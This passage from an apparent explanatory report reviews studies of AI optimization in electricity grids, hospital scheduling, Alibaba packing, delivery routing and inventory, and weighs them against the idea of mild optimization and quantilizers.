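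Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each case, with 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 AI operators of each type. With few AI operators, welfare rose steadily to nearly the best possible level. With more, it rose faster, but a growing number of runs then dropped to a much worse level and stayed there. The operators without AI had been stabilizing the grid, because others could easily make up for their small mistakes.

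| Case | Final welfare, on the model's own scale |
|---|---|
| One or three AI operators of each type, average | About −15,000 |
| AI operators limited to actions near their current one | About −970,000 |
| Runs that dropped to the worse level | About −4.5 million |

Limiting the AI operators' choices kept the grid stable but reduced welfare. If every unrestricted run ended at either the first or the last figure in the table, the limit would justify the lost welfare when more than about 21% of runs would otherwise have dropped. The paper's main text doesn't report how many runs dropped, so it is unclear whether grids with many adopters exceed that threshold.

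The damage came from occasional terrible choices rather than from searching too well, so the result supports mild optimization less than it seems to. When Tapia and colleagues made AI operators more likely to pick the best action, the grid didn't decline in the same way. Their remedy is closer to a safety margin, such as a limit on how far a plant may change its output at once. A quantilizer also chooses at random, but it draws only from the best part of a trusted distribution, which should contain few terrible actions.

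Tapia and colleagues also couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and they warn that a different algorithm might not behave this way. The operators in their model act separately, whereas an ISO schedules plants together. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority might be able to recover from the mistakes.

RAND's article for general readers also describes a model of one very cold week in Europe. AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%, while AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. The article recommends that regulators let companies test AI away from the live grid first, and that they require companies to report its use, as New York now does.

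### Trials in hospitals

Hospitals have tested AI predictions more rigorously than AI-made schedules. Strömblad, Baxter-King and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 683 patients at a New York cancer centre (*Effect of a Predictive Model on Planned Surgical Duration Accuracy*, 2021). For half of them, a machine-learning model predicted how long the operation would take. Its average error was 49.5 minutes, compared with 59.3 for the usual method, and patients' average wait fell from about 49 minutes to 16.

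Although the trial covered only two surgical departments at one hospital, it shows that a hospital can reduce delays without losing any efficiency by correcting the estimates that an optimizer would otherwise exploit. But the average error was still nearly 50 minutes, which leaves an optimizer large errors to exploit.

In *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (2022), King, Farrington and colleagues predicted how many emergency patients a London hospital would soon have to admit. The average error was 4.0 admissions, compared with 6.5 for a simpler benchmark. Bed managers can use the forecast to prepare beds, but they still decide which patients get them. If the forecast is too low, patients wait and staff have to find room.

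### Larger boxes and familiar routes

Alibaba's warehouses are the clearest case of a company choosing a plan that its own software ranks lower. The packing software chose the smallest box that would hold an order, but workers sometimes couldn't fit everything in and had to switch to a larger one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, trained a model to predict which orders would lead workers to switch. The software then suggested a larger box for those orders from the start.

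In a randomized trial at Alibaba, assigning larger boxes to some orders reduced the share of those orders for which workers switched boxes from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%. Larger boxes are less efficient if only empty space is measured, but they save time. Alibaba didn't need a mandate because it both paid for the extra cardboard and benefited from the faster packing. It could also measure that benefit within weeks, which an operator guarding against a rare blackout can't do.

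In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a contest in which teams studied about 6,000 past delivery routes and predicted the order in which experienced drivers would make their stops. Drivers know about parking and awkward entrances that the map leaves out, so the shortest route isn't always the best. A carrier with records like these could use human decisions to build something close to a trusted base distribution for a quantilizer, which a modern ISO can't easily do.

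AI for inventory is moving towards closer optimization. *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial at the Chinese retailer JD.com of a system that decides directly how much stock to order. The system reduced the cost of holding stock and the cost of running out. Because the trial took place in ordinary months, it can't show how well the system would work if an earthquake closed a supplier.

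### Advice, inaccuracy and deliberate mildness

Advisory AI, inaccurate AI and deliberate mildness can be mistaken for one another. With advisory AI, a person can reject the plan, but the software may have searched as hard as it could to find it. A dispatcher who sees only the cheapest schedule, and isn't told that six plants share a pipeline, has little reason to object. An inaccurate system returns a worse plan because it can't find or recognise a better one. With deliberate mildness, the operator could have had a higher-scoring plan and chose not to use it.

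| Use of AI | What it improves | Deliberate limit on search | Safety guarantee | Who bears a worse result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISO's demand forecast | Accuracy | None | None reported | Electricity buyers |
| GE Vernova's solver aid | Speed | None | None reported; line limits need a full check | Electricity buyers and plant owners |
| Edison's connection studies | Speed | None reported | None reported | Customers waiting for a connection |
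| New York surgery trial | Accuracy | None | None | Patients and staff |
| Alibaba's boxes | Packing time | Partial, for selected orders | None | Alibaba |
| SAILS | Cost and on-time delivery of drugs | None reported | Intended | Drug companies and patients |

If an operator switches to better software when it arrives, its earlier efficiency losses probably came from inaccuracy rather than mildness. US grid operators, for example, accepted the worse schedules from Lagrangian relaxation only until mixed-integer programming was fast enough to replace it.
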